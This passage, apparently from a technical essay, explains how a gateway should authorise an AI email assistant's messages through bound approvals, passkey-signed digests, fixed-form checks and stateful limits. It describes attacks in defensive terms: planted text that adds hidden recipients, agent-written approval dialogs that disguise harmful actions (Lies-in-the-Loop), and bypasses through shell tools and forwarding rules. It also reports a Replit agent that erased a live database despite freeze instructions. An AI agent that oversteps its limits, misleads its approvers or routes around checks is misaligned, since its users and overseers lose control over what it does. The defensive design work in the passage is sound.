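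Bhatia and Neuman also cite a mathematical result, although their argument doesn't depend on it. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, prove that no program can decide for every possible agent whether it will always stay within its permissions. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and deletes everything if that program ever stops. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The proof concerns all the future behaviour of arbitrary agents, so it doesn't prevent Maria's gateway from quickly comparing the recipient of one finished email with omar@ledger.example.

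A practical difficulty remains in choosing how confident the judge must be. Shi, Du and colleagues propose dividing trust in the agent's information and plan by the risk of the action:

safety margin = (trust in information × trust in plan) / risk

The system acts if the judge's score is above a high threshold, refuses if it is below a low one, and asks the user if it falls in between. Bhatia and Neuman object that nobody can tune these thresholds properly without knowing what users really intended. A developer can partly address this by asking several careful readers whether an email goes beyond the instruction and comparing the judge's scores with their answers. This tests the judge against Maria's expressed intent but won't reveal preferences she never stated.

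They would also set the threshold mainly by whether the action can be undone. Maria can't take back a promise once Omar has read it, so the judge should require more confidence for sending the note than for saving it as a draft. Her gateway also shouldn't accept a confidence score from another company's agent, because it can't check the score without seeing the conversation behind it. It should make its own assessment from Maria's sentence.

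The main reply to Bhatia and Neuman is that narrow tasks and explicit limits leave much less to estimate. The experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this. They added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, then had the same judges assess the same actions. The share of out-of-scope actions that the judge approved fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. False blocks also fell, to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

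In a common test across several models, showing judges the results of earlier tool calls cut misses from 9% to 2% when the rules were explicit, but didn't reduce them when the rules were unstated. Those results may contain planted text, so a gateway should pass on only the facts that a rule refers to, such as the owner of a file.

The reply is limited because someone has to write the rules. Yang and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark's answer key, which made them complete and correct, and didn't test partial or mistaken rules. Some of the uncertainty therefore moves from judging the email to interpreting the instruction, and Maria can correct a mistaken interpretation before the agent acts.

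How much the judge has to estimate depends on the user's request. When the recipient, attachment and number of emails are fixed, the judge only has to estimate whether the covering note fits the request. If the user says "Tell Omar where things stand with Northwind", the limits can still restrict who receives the email, but the judge has to estimate whether the dispute belongs in it.

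## Asking the user to approve the finished email

A judge can only estimate whether Maria's request covers the sentence about the delivery charge, but Maria can read the sentence and decide. Her decision has to apply to a particular email, though. If the assistant asks "Shall I send it?" in the chat and she answers "Yes", nothing ties her answer to the recipients, the attachment or the final wording. The assistant could change any of them afterwards, or describe one email and send another.

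A bound approval is an approval that is valid for one exact email and for no altered version of it.

### From draft to approval

1. Freeze the email. When the mail agent submits the email, the gateway stores a complete copy that no agent can edit. If an agent wants to change a word, it has to submit a new email.
2. Compute a digest of the copy. The digest has to cover the sender, every recipient, the subject, the body, the attachments and the identifier of Maria's intent record. If it left out the blind-copy field, an agent could add a hidden recipient without changing the digest.
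3. Display the email. Software outside the agents' control shows Maria the fields of the stored copy.
4. Sign. If she accepts, her device signs the digest together with an approval number, an expiry time and a random value.
5. Accept the approval once. The gateway checks the signature and the expiry time and marks the approval as used in the same step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. It then releases the stored email, after comparing the approved digest with the outgoing message.

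Five minutes is a reasonable lifetime for the approval, since Maria is already looking at the screen. It should lapse sooner if she cancels her instruction or if a newer Northwind invoice arrives and the attachment is no longer the latest one.

Real products have got these steps wrong. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent went on to do, even though nothing had changed between approval and action. In the other five, the approval stayed usable after the facts it was based on had changed.

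### Who describes the email

Many coding agents write the text of their own approval dialogs, and an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop exploits this. A hijacked agent describes a harmful action as harmless, or adds so much filler that the harmful part scrolls out of view, and the user approves the action without seeing what it does.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, gives the name consent integrity to the property that such dialogs lack. It has four conditions:

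- A trusted program produces the description from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security.
- The description and the user's answer travel over a path on which the agent can neither draw nor reply.
- No other action can run under the same consent.

The idea comes from digital signatures and from hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. These wallets have their own small screens so that a compromised computer can't show the user false payment details.

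The second condition is the hardest for coding agents, because a command can be disguised or can run a program that nobody has inspected. Weng therefore settles for a weaker version, in which the software must label something as uninspectable if it can't interpret it, instead of presenting it as safe. Email is much closer to the hardware wallet, because Maria can read the recipients and text herself, provided the gateway sends plain text. A formatted email can contain hidden text or load pictures later, so Omar might see something different from what she approved.

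Weng built and tested the part that interprets commands, but only assumed that a trusted path exists and that every action passes through the checking program. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a more complete system for agents that operate a web browser. Just before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the real recipient and amount from the form, including hidden fields. The code shows them on a card in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't alter them. The card also shows whether the recipient came from the user's instruction or from the page, and its most prominent button is "Deny". When the form goes out, the code checks that the recipient and amount still match the approved ones.

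In one test, a button labelled "Save draft" transfers $5,000 to an attacker. An ordinary dialog repeats the label, while the card shows the transfer. The table gives the combined results for the five main models.

| Approval | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed | Questions per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Dialog based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
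| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

The simulated user refused every action that the card marked as high-risk, so the zero shows that the software flagged every attack in the test, not that people would have stopped them. The comparison between the two dialogs still shows that an approval step offers almost no protection when an attacker can influence the description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested language models as approvers. The models caught 98% of bad requests when the display came from the actual call, but only 30% when it came from the agent.

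The card's test for risky recipients would need changing for Maria. It flags an address if neither the address nor its domain appears in the user's instruction. This catches a stranger who registers an address beginning with "sarah" when the user has asked to email Sarah. But Maria wrote only "Omar", so the card would flag omar@ledger.example too. Her gateway can instead use its lineage records, which show that the address came from her contacts.

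### Signing with a passkey

Maria probably already has a suitable key, called a passkey. It is a private key that her phone, computer or security key holds and uses only after she agrees, typically with a fingerprint or PIN. Websites use passkeys to sign users in under a standard called WebAuthn, whose current version is *Web Authentication* (2026) from W3C, the web standards consortium. The site sends a random value, called the challenge, and the device returns a signature that covers it. The site checks the signature with the public key it stored when the user registered.

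To turn this into an approval, the gateway can derive the challenge from the email:

```
email digest = SHA-256(all fields of the frozen email)
challenge    = SHA-256(email digest, approval number,
                       expiry time, random value)
```

The gateway keeps the inputs, so it or an auditor can later recompute the challenge and confirm which email the signature belongs to. The random value stops anyone from reusing an old signature, which was the challenge's original purpose.

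However, the device signs the challenge without displaying the email. Maria's phone asks for her fingerprint and may name the site, but WebAuthn specifies no way to show her what the challenge stands for. If the assistant's page showed her the email, it could display a harmless version and request a signature for a different one. The same trusted software must therefore display the email and request the signature. WebAuthn helps because a passkey works only for the site that registered it, so the assistant's page can't request a signature from the gateway's passkey.

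The gateway should also require the device to check Maria's fingerprint or PIN. By default, a site requests this check but does not require it, and without it an agent that controls her computer might get a signature more easily. Many passkeys synchronise across a user's devices, so a signature may not show which device Maria used. Weng notes that the path to the user is strongest on a separate device. Approving on her phone would keep the display out of reach of an agent running on her laptop.

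W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), still a draft, has the browser show the payee and amount in a way that a malicious website can't bypass, then include them in the data that the passkey signs. It also allows a second signature, made with a key that never leaves one device. The draft calls putting payment details in the challenge a misuse, partly because every bank would invent its own format. The same objection applies to the email digest above, but email has no equivalent standard, so a developer has to define the format and build the display.

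### The precedent in payment rules

European banks have had to tie approvals to particular transactions for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) requires this for remote electronic payments, under the name dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, the approval code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The bank may accept each code only once. It must also protect the displayed information from tampering, because a correct code doesn't protect a payer who saw the wrong payee.

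The rules also allow one code to approve several payments if it is specific to the total amount and the listed payees. Maria could likewise approve 12 customer emails together by signing a digest of the whole list, although she would probably read the later ones less carefully.

Dynamic linking covers only two values, which is enough for a payment, but a bound approval has to cover everything in the email, so it takes longer to check. Maria can verify €280 and a shop's name at a glance, but she has to read the covering note.

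The EU is replacing its payment laws. Member states' ambassadors approved an agreement on the new legislation in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

### What Maria should see

For the note about the dispute, her screen could show the following.

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Your request | "Find Northwind's latest invoice and email it to our accountant, Omar." |
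| To | Omar, omar@ledger.example (in your contacts; you have emailed this address before) |
| Cc and Bcc | Nobody |
| Subject | Northwind invoice |
| Attachment | One PDF from Northwind's message of 3 December, with a button to open it |
| Full text | "Hi Omar, here is Northwind's latest invoice. We're disputing the delivery charge with them. Please tell them we'll pay the rest early." |
| Where the text came from | The agent that wrote this note also read your messages about the delivery charge |
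| The assistant's explanation (not checked) | "Sending Omar the invoice, as you asked" |
| Buttons | Don't send (selected), Edit, Send |

The screen should show the blind-copy line even when it is empty, because Maria can't notice a missing line. It should mark any address that is new to her and show that address in full, since showing only "Omar" would hide a wrong domain. For a mailing list, it should show the members. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* points out that the same approved call can have a different effect once software expands an alias, and proposes a trial run of risky actions before the user decides.

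The assistant's explanation in the example is accurate but omits the promise to pay early. The explanation should therefore come last, in its own box, and a developer could reasonably leave it out. If Maria edits the note, the gateway freezes the edited version and she signs that one.

The approval request says where the text came from because correct fields can still mislead the user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to put the individual invoice entries into a file called report.csv and ask permission to email it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user needs to know what went into the file.

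They recommend that an approval screen quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state in one sentence the combined effect of that action and earlier steps, and link that sentence to the events it is based on. They tested this on 80 unpaid volunteers, who each saw one of four screens and judged six acceptable and six unacceptable requests.

| Screen | Unacceptable requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
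|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, original request and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last change, moving from the log to linked consequences, may have helped, but the study was too small to rule out that it had no effect. With either screen, people approved seven of 30 requests when the violation depended on several earlier steps. Even with the best screen, they approved about a quarter of the requests they should have refused.

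Those volunteers were also given correct consequence statements. In actual use, the monitoring software would have to produce these statements, and in a separate test it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Maria would get no warning about violations it missed.

### Approval fatigue

People read less carefully when they have approved many similar requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they pause over some requests but tend to approve a request without much scrutiny when it looks familiar or they are in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

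tianpan.co (2026), a blog, reports a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, is better evidence.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of deciding when an agent should ask its user for approval. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the assigned task. One group was asked to approve every action. A second was asked only about actions that a model had picked out, which included all seven that exceeded the task. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending,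 deleting and reading private data.

| | Asked every time | Model chose when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. They then approved a larger share of the actions they were asked about than the other groups did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. But it doesn't support the idea that people who ask to be consulted will look more carefully.

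The people who got ten questions also didn't refuse more than those who got 18. But the session lasted about 11 minutes, so it couldn't show what happens after weeks of daily prompts.

### When to ask

If the gateway asks about every email, nothing goes out without Maria's approval, but she does much of the work she hoped to delegate. The next table estimates the burden for 10,000 emails, of which 10 are unauthorised. It combines the best results from Hossain and colleagues with the invented judge from the earlier calculation, which catches 95% of unauthorised emails and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

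| | Ask about every email | Ask when the judge objects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10,000 | 209 |
| Unauthorised emails stopped | 7.6 of 10 | 7.2 of 10 |
| Authorised emails refused by mistake | 1,415 | 28 |
| Time spent deciding | 92 hours | 1.9 hours |

Asking about every email stops slightly more unauthorised ones, but costs nearly 50 times as much. The estimate assumes that Maria reads the ten-thousandth email as carefully as the volunteers read their twelfth, which makes the results in the first column too favourable. She would also recognise her own emails better than the volunteers recognised a stranger's, so she would probably refuse fewer by mistake. Half the requests in the study were unacceptable, but someone who almost never sees a bad email may stop looking for one.

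An agent could ask for approval only when an email has a new recipient or sensitive content. Checking for new recipients doesn't depend on a model's judgment, though checking for sensitive content may. This rule would stop the copy to billing@northwind-pay.example if an earlier check failed. But it wouldn't stop the promise to pay early, because Omar is a known contact and the promise isn't confidential.

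Whatever rule the developer chooses, the agent will send some emails without asking the user, and an attacker will look for ways to make malicious emails resemble them. Weng measured a similar risk for commands, using software that let a list of trusted tools run without a prompt. The software silently passed 10.0% of 1,330 known abuses, all through tools on the list. Yet the list was still so short that the software marked 87.0% of 28,798 ordinary commands as uninspectable. A longer list would reduce the number of prompts but let more abuses through.

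The European payment rules are a model for controlling such exceptions. A bank may skip the full check for a payee on the customer's trusted list, but the customer has to pass the check to add someone. The bank may also skip it for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. Payments of up to €30 are exempt until they total €100 or there have been five in a row. Banks may also exempt payments they assess as low-risk, but only while their fraud rate stays below a set level, and auditors must review the figures.

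Most of this applies to email too. Maria should have to give a bound approval before the gateway adds anyone to the list of people it may email without asking her. A fixed note sent with a routine invoice resembles a repeat payment. The gateway can also occasionally ask her about an email that doesn't need her approval, which would show how many bad ones are getting through. The small-payment exemption has no good equivalent, because a short email can still do harm.

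For Maria's assistant, a sensible policy would be:

- Send without asking if the email meets every limit, Maria named the recipient, and the note is a fixed text or the judge finds nothing to object to.
- Ask if a recipient is new or Maria didn't name them, if the content is sensitive for that recipient, or if the judge still objects after the agent has revised the note.
- Refuse without asking if company policy forbids the email or an address appears only in outside mail.

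The gateway's retry limit should also apply to these questions. European banks must block a payer after at most five failed attempts in a row.

A policy like this may be hard to find in a finished product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found in May 2026 that no product had adopted asking the user according to risk, although it was the only approach claimed to combine few questions with high security. The usual alternatives were "always allow" buttons, which gradually widen what the agent may do, and sandboxes, which somebody has to configure correctly.

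### How approval relates to the original instruction

If the note contains only "Here is Northwind's latest invoice", Maria's approval completes her instruction. It confirms the wording, the file and the choice of Omar, which her instruction left partly open. The instruction is still necessary because it gave the agents a reason to start, gave the gateway limits to enforce before she saw anything, and gives her something to compare the email with.

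If she reads the note about the dispute and approves it, her approval authorises the parts that go beyond her instruction. She didn't originally ask the assistant to tell Omar about the dispute, but she has now decided that it may. For the same reason, the approvals in Yan's experiment were not necessarily all mistakes. Participants approved a call to the airport, which nobody had requested, in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the group. Some of them may have clicked carelessly, but others may have thought the call was a good idea, and outside an experiment their informed approval would have authorised it.

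When the assistant proposes an email that Maria never mentioned, such as a payment reminder to a customer, only her approval authorises it. The gateway should then create a new intent record that contains the displayed email and labels it as the assistant's words.

By approving the note, Maria can widen limits that came from her own request, but she can't lift her employer's ban on sending invoices outside the company. Her approval also doesn't authorise the sub-agent's earlier decision to read the messages about the dispute. If Omar replies with a question about the delivery charge, the assistant needs new authority to answer him.

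## Checking the email at the moment of sending

Maria's approval and every earlier check protect her only if a program, the gateway, enforces them when the email is sent. Only the gateway holds the credentials for sending from her account, and every request to send passes through it. It sends nothing if a check fails or returns no result.

A restriction in the agent's context can't replace a check at the moment of sending. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The same credential worked on both the test and live systems, so the instructions were the only safeguard.

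### Closing the other routes

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) restates three long-standing requirements for a program in the gateway's position: attackers must be unable to tamper with it, every relevant action must pass through it, and it must be small enough for people to check. For email, the second is the hardest to meet. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) points out that this requirement is met only if the gateway alone has the credentials and the network access.

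*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway with two agent programs whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. A developer therefore has to disable the overlapping tools and verify that they stay disabled, block the agent's other network connections, and keep passwords and tokens off the agent's machine.

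An assistant can also get information to an outsider without calling send_email. It could create a forwarding rule, attach the invoice to a calendar invitation, share the file so that the storage service emails a notification, or use a browser in which Maria is signed in to her mail. *CONTINUITY* (2026) tests such a bypass, and the forbidden effect occurs even though every check on the normal route works.

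*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) has developers list every route to each kind of effect and show that each route passes through a check. The paper's reference list covers 12 kinds of effect through five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. Two routes to the same effect get the same decision, but permission prepared for one isn't valid on the other, because the other route's default settings may differ. The guarantee covers only the listed routes, so a forwarding rule that nobody thought of would remain unchecked.

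Enclosing the agent reduces dependence on such a list. Hempel and colleagues run the agent in a virtual machine and monitor the machine's outside connections. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as file or network operations. Maria's assistant could run in a similar enclosure that lets it connect only to its model provider and the gateway.

### Where to put the gateway

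Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between context and control. A check close to the model has more information about the task, while a check close to the mail service is harder to bypass.

| Placement | Information available | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process, as a wrapper around send_email | Maria's instruction, earlier tool calls and the source of each value | Scripts, built-in tools and sub-agents that don't use the wrapper; an intruder in the process, who could alter the check or take the credentials |
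| In a separate service | The finished email and any records that other components supply | Routes that use other credentials; false records from a compromised agent program |
| At the mail provider | Every email from Maria's account, whichever program submitted it | Whether the email fits her instruction, unless somebody supplies the records; messages sent through other services, such as Slack |

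A separate service is the best choice for Maria. Her mail provider can support it without interpreting any instructions, by granting the send scope only to the gateway.

If the gateway carries out the agent's mailbox searches, it can itself record which message each address and file came from. To attach the invoice, the agent passes the file's identifier to the gateway, which fetches the file. The gateway can't detect which text a model used to write the covering note, so the software around the model has to supply that part of the lineage.

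The gateway also has to send the email itself. By default, Kodathala's gateway returns a verdict and leaves the agent program to act on it. A compromised program that still had mail credentials could send the email despite a refusal. Giving the gateway the credentials instead removes that risk but makes it a more valuable target for attackers. Kodathala acknowledges that an intruder who fully controls the gateway's machine defeats the design.

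### Putting the email into one fixed form

The same email can take many forms. A mailing list's name may stand for 40 people, and a formatted message may contain two versions of its text. If the gateway checks one form and the mail service acts on another, the check doesn't show that the email sent was authorised. The gateway therefore converts each request into a fixed form, runs every check on that form and builds the outgoing message from it.

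| Part of the email | Fixed form | Problem this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| To, Cc and Bcc | Three lists of complete addresses, with display names removed and domains in lower case | The name "Omar" beside a stranger's address |
| Reply-To | Empty, or Maria's own address | Omar's answer going to a stranger |
| Aliases and mailing lists | The current members' addresses | An outsider on an internal-looking list |
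| Attachments | The name, type, size and digest of each file | A different file under the same name |
| Links | The full address that each link opens | Link text that shows one site and opens another |
| Body | Plain text | Hidden text and remotely loaded pictures |
| Any other field | Refused | A setting that the checks ignore and the mail service obeys |

A blind copy can reach an address that appears nowhere in the message, because mail servers deliver to a separate list of recipients, called the envelope, rather than to those in the visible headers. In testing an attack that adds a blind copy, *ZoneClaw* (2026) examined the sent message's To and Bcc headers and, separately, its envelope. Maria's gateway should generate the headers and the envelope from the same checked lists. It should also refuse line breaks in the subject and address fields, since poorly written mail software can treat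 the text after a line break as a new header.

A formatted email often carries its text twice, once as plain text and once as HTML, the language of web pages. Omar's mail program normally shows only one version, so an agent could put a harmless note in the plain text and a promise to pay early in the HTML. The gateway can prevent this by accepting only plain text from the agent. If Maria wants formatting, the gateway can generate the HTML from the text it has checked.

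The digest of an attached invoice fixes its contents, but if the email links to a shared file instead, somebody can replace the file after the gateway has checked the link.

A request can also refer to content without including it. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a run in which three agents sent external notices about a compliance audit. Two wrote the findings in the message, while the third passed only the identifier of a draft that contained them. A check that reads only the tool's name or the identifier would miss the disclosure. If an agent asks the gateway to send draft 17, the gateway has to load the draft, freeze its contents and check them.

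Addresses that look alike may belong to different people. Some providers deliver mail for omar+invoices@ledger.example to Omar's usual mailbox, but others don't, so the gateway should treat it as a different address. *CONTINUITY* recommends normalising Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character. Normalisation makes two encodings of the same accented letter match. It doesn't merge a Latin "o" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, and it shouldn't, because an address containing the Cyrillic letter isn't Omar's. Even when an address matches exactly, the gateway can't find out whether Omar's own mail server forwards his mail to somebody else.

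*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) computes the digest from the complete request, written in a standard form of JSON, before removing any private details. The service rejects a request that contains a field it doesn't recognise. For email, ignoring an unknown field would be riskier, because the mail service might act on that field.

The conversion may fail to recognise that two requests have the same effect, or it may treat two different effects as the same. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested for both errors in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, using 648 pairs of tool calls. Conversion rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%, and they found no case where two different effects were converted to the same form.

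### The decision procedure

The gateway runs the following procedure for each send request. "Require" means the gateway stops unless the condition is true. A missing record, an error or a timeout counts as false.

```
email  = fixed_form(request)
record = intent_store[request.record_id]

require record is genuine, active and unexpired
require delegation chain runs from record to this agent
require company policy and record.limits permit email
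require every value in email has an acceptable source

ask = recipient is new, or content is sensitive for that recipient
if note is not an agreed fixed text:
    if judge(record.text, email) objects or gives no answer:
        ask = true

if ask:
    require Maria's unused approval of digest(email) for this record

in one step:
    require record, chain and approval are still valid
    require limits still allow one more email
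    count this email and mark any approval as used
send the stored email
```

The fixed checks run first because they take little compute and an attacker can't change their result with persuasive wording. If the judge flags a problem, the agent can first revise the note and submit it as a new request. Maria is asked only if the judge still flags a problem. If she doesn't answer, the email isn't sent. The UT Austin slides warn developers never to treat an approver's unavailability as permission.

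Every check has to refer to the same intent record. Suppose Maria approves an email under one instruction, then replaces that instruction and approves nothing under the new one. A gateway that looked separately for any valid approval and any active instruction would accept the old approval with the new instruction. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake evidence pooling. In his design, each piece of evidence identifies the authorisation it belongs to, and the service rejects evidence from different authorisations even if every piece is genuine and current.

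The last line sends the gateway's stored copy, never a new version from the agent. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure whether an action could change after approval in eight agent programs. In four of them, another component or an edited history could change what ran.

### Five versions of Maria's email

The table shows the procedure applied to five requests. The note in each is "Here is Northwind's latest invoice." In the fourth, Maria had never saved Omar's address. Her mail program had created a contact called Omar from a stranger's message, and the assistant's software copied the false address into the limits.

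| Email | Check that decides | Result | If that check were absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faithful email | Task fit: the judge finds that the note only names the attachment | Sent | This email would still go out, but so would a note promising early payment |
| With a blind copy to billing@northwind-pay.example | Limits: the Bcc list must be empty | Refused | The lineage check would refuse the address because it came from a stranger's message. Without either, the stranger gets the invoice and Omar can't tell |
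| With last year's invoice | Limits: the file's digest doesn't match | Refused | The old invoice also came from Northwind, so its lineage is acceptable. Omar would get the wrong file unless the judge or Maria noticed |
| To an address for Omar that came from an inbound message | Lineage: an outsider supplied the address | Refused | The limits permit the address. The gateway would ask Maria because the recipient is new, and she would have to spot the false domain |
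| The faithful email, sent again after she cancelled | Intent record: its state is "cancelled" | Refused | The limit of one email would stop it. Without either, Omar gets a second copy |

The last case would be more dangerous if Maria had cancelled before the first email went out, because the count would still be zero and only the record's state would stop the email. The third and fourth cases also depend on a single fixed check, with a model or a person as the only backup. If the software had put the old invoice's digest into the limits by mistake, the gateway would send the wrong file.

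### Limits that cover several emails

An assistant with permission to answer customer mail could reveal a confidential price list one line at a time, in 50 replies that each look harmless. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which three purchases of $90 each stay within a limit of $100 per purchase but together exceed a daily limit of $250. Checking each purchase separately can't detect this, so the system has to keep a running total.

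Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, distinguish stateless policies, which depend only on the request ("only to Omar"), from stateful ones, which also depend on what has already happened ("only one email"). For Maria's customer mail, the gateway could count emails per instruction, new outside recipients per day and attachments per recipient. *AGATE* (2026) supports such limits on each call, the running total and the number of uses, and deducts from them before the tool runs.

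All agents working for Maria have to share the same totals, or an assistant could get around a limit by starting more sub-agents. *FactGate* (2026) does this for database queries, with one disclosure budget for a task's queries, retries and delegated subtasks. It tracks which items have been disclosed instead of just adding up amounts, so fetching the same item again doesn't count against the budget twice.

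Total disclosure is harder to limit in prose, which has no fields to count. A gateway can count emails to a customer exactly, but it can't reliably determine how much of a price list several differently worded replies have revealed. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in their review that limits the total use of information according to the user's task. FactGate comes closer, but only for structured data.

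Tracking what each file contains covers part of the gap. A monitor built by Hossain and colleagues records which earlier data went into a file and compares the result with the user's restriction. Hossain and colleagues tested it as a gate on two small models, with 120 malicious runs each. Runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. In a separate test of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor detected 69 with its memory of those steps and 16 without it.

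*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that when permissions are used up by sending, widening one can block legitimate work. Suppose the gateway checks two permissions in order, the first for one email to Priya and the second for one email to Omar. The assistant can write to Omar and then to Priya. If Maria widens the first permission to "Priya or Omar", the email to Omar uses it up and the email to Priya fails, because the remaining permission covers only Omar. Omar could also now receive two emails. Agenra includes a check that a revised policy preserves the workflows the old one allowed. In a test on 51 sample revisions, it certified all 21 that preserved those workflows and none of the other 30. The check doesn't establish that a revision is safe, since raising Maria's limit from one email to two would also preserve every old workflow.

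### Changes between the check and the send

A check can be correct when it runs and out of date a moment later. Maria may cancel, a newer invoice may arrive, or someone may add an outsider to a mailing list. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied such faults in agents with a benchmark of 66 tasks. Rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging the tools that check with those that act reduced the share of affected runs only from 12% to 8%.

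Simultaneous requests cause the same problem. In Peng and Wu's example, a team has spent nine of its ten credits when two agents each ask to spend one. Both requests pass, and the total reaches 11. Similarly, two mail agents could both read "emails sent: 0" and each write to Omar. The procedure above prevents this by checking and updating the count in one step that no other request can interrupt. A single lock on all of Maria's mail would also work, but every email would have to wait while she considered one approval. Peng and Wu's design protects only the information that a decision depends on, so her customer replies could continue.

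The check needs to cover the user's permission as well as whether the email has changed. Santos-Grueiro had agents fix software bugs and publish the results, but revoked their permission to publish to the live system without telling them. A service that checked only for changes to the published material carried out all 12 forbidden publications, while one that rechecked the permission as part of publishing carried out none. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agents then published to a test system for which they had separate permission, so the refusal didn't end their useful work.

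If the list's members or the latest invoice have changed, the gateway should stop and have the assistant prepare a new email.

The gateway can't update its own records and hand the email to an outside mail provider in one indivisible step, so it needs a definite moment after which cancelling is too late. Xu and colleagues record cancellation and the start of execution in the same ledger, and whichever is recorded first takes effect. Maria's gateway could leave more time to cancel by holding each email for 30 seconds and repeating the final checks at the end.

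### Retries and duplicate emails

If the mail provider accepts an email but its reply to the assistant gets lost, the assistant can't tell whether Omar has received the email and may well send it again. Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again.

| What happened to the first attempt | Runs in which the agent repeated it |
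|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58.0% |
| The request timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24.0% |

Single-use tokens stop an agent from using the same token twice, but a server that records only tokens will issue a new one if the agent repeats the request. To stop the agent from reusing an instruction, the gateway has to record that the instruction has been used.

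In the design by Xu and colleagues, each permitted use moves through three states: issued, prepared and committed. Before contacting the mail provider, the gateway marks the use as prepared and assigns it a fixed key. If no reply arrives, the gateway retries with the same key. A provider that supports these keys recognises the repeat and returns the earlier result without sending anything. Once the gateway receives a receipt with that key, it marks the use as committed. In 12,000 tests that interrupted and restarted the process, the design produced no duplicates when the receiving service supported the keys. Without that support, the design can limit the number of attempts it authorises but can't guarantee that the email is sent exactly once.

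Ordinary mail delivery has no such key. If the provider preserves identifiers, the gateway can give each email its own and look for it in Maria's sent folder before retrying. If that check is inconclusive, the gateway should tell Maria that the email may have gone out, since a missing receipt doesn't prove that sending failed.

Under *Agenra*'s stricter rule, a failed attempt also uses up the permission. This prevents duplicates from retries, but one network fault would leave Omar without his invoice until Maria gave a new instruction. Checking the sent folder and retrying is reasonable for an invoice, but the stricter rule is safer for a message that would do harm if it arrived twice, such as a purchase order.

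Comparing digests won't catch every duplicate either. If the sub-agent rewrites the covering note before the second attempt, the email has a new digest even though Omar would receive the same invoice again. The gateway should therefore count emails per instruction. Maria can still resend an email deliberately. If Omar says he never received the invoice and she tells the assistant to send it again, that instruction creates a new intent record with its own limit of one email.

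### Delay and wrongly refused emails

The fixed checks take very little time.

| Work measured | Added time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether policy permits a call | At most 0.03 ms | Kodathala |
| Rechecking authority at the moment of action | 0.17 to 0.63 ms | Santos-Grueiro |
| Recording each use so that retries don't repeat it | 0.92 ms on average | Xu and colleagues |
| Intercepting a network request | About 1.2 ms | Hempel and colleagues |
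| Tracing files and checking their combined effect | 24 ms (median) | Hossain and colleagues |

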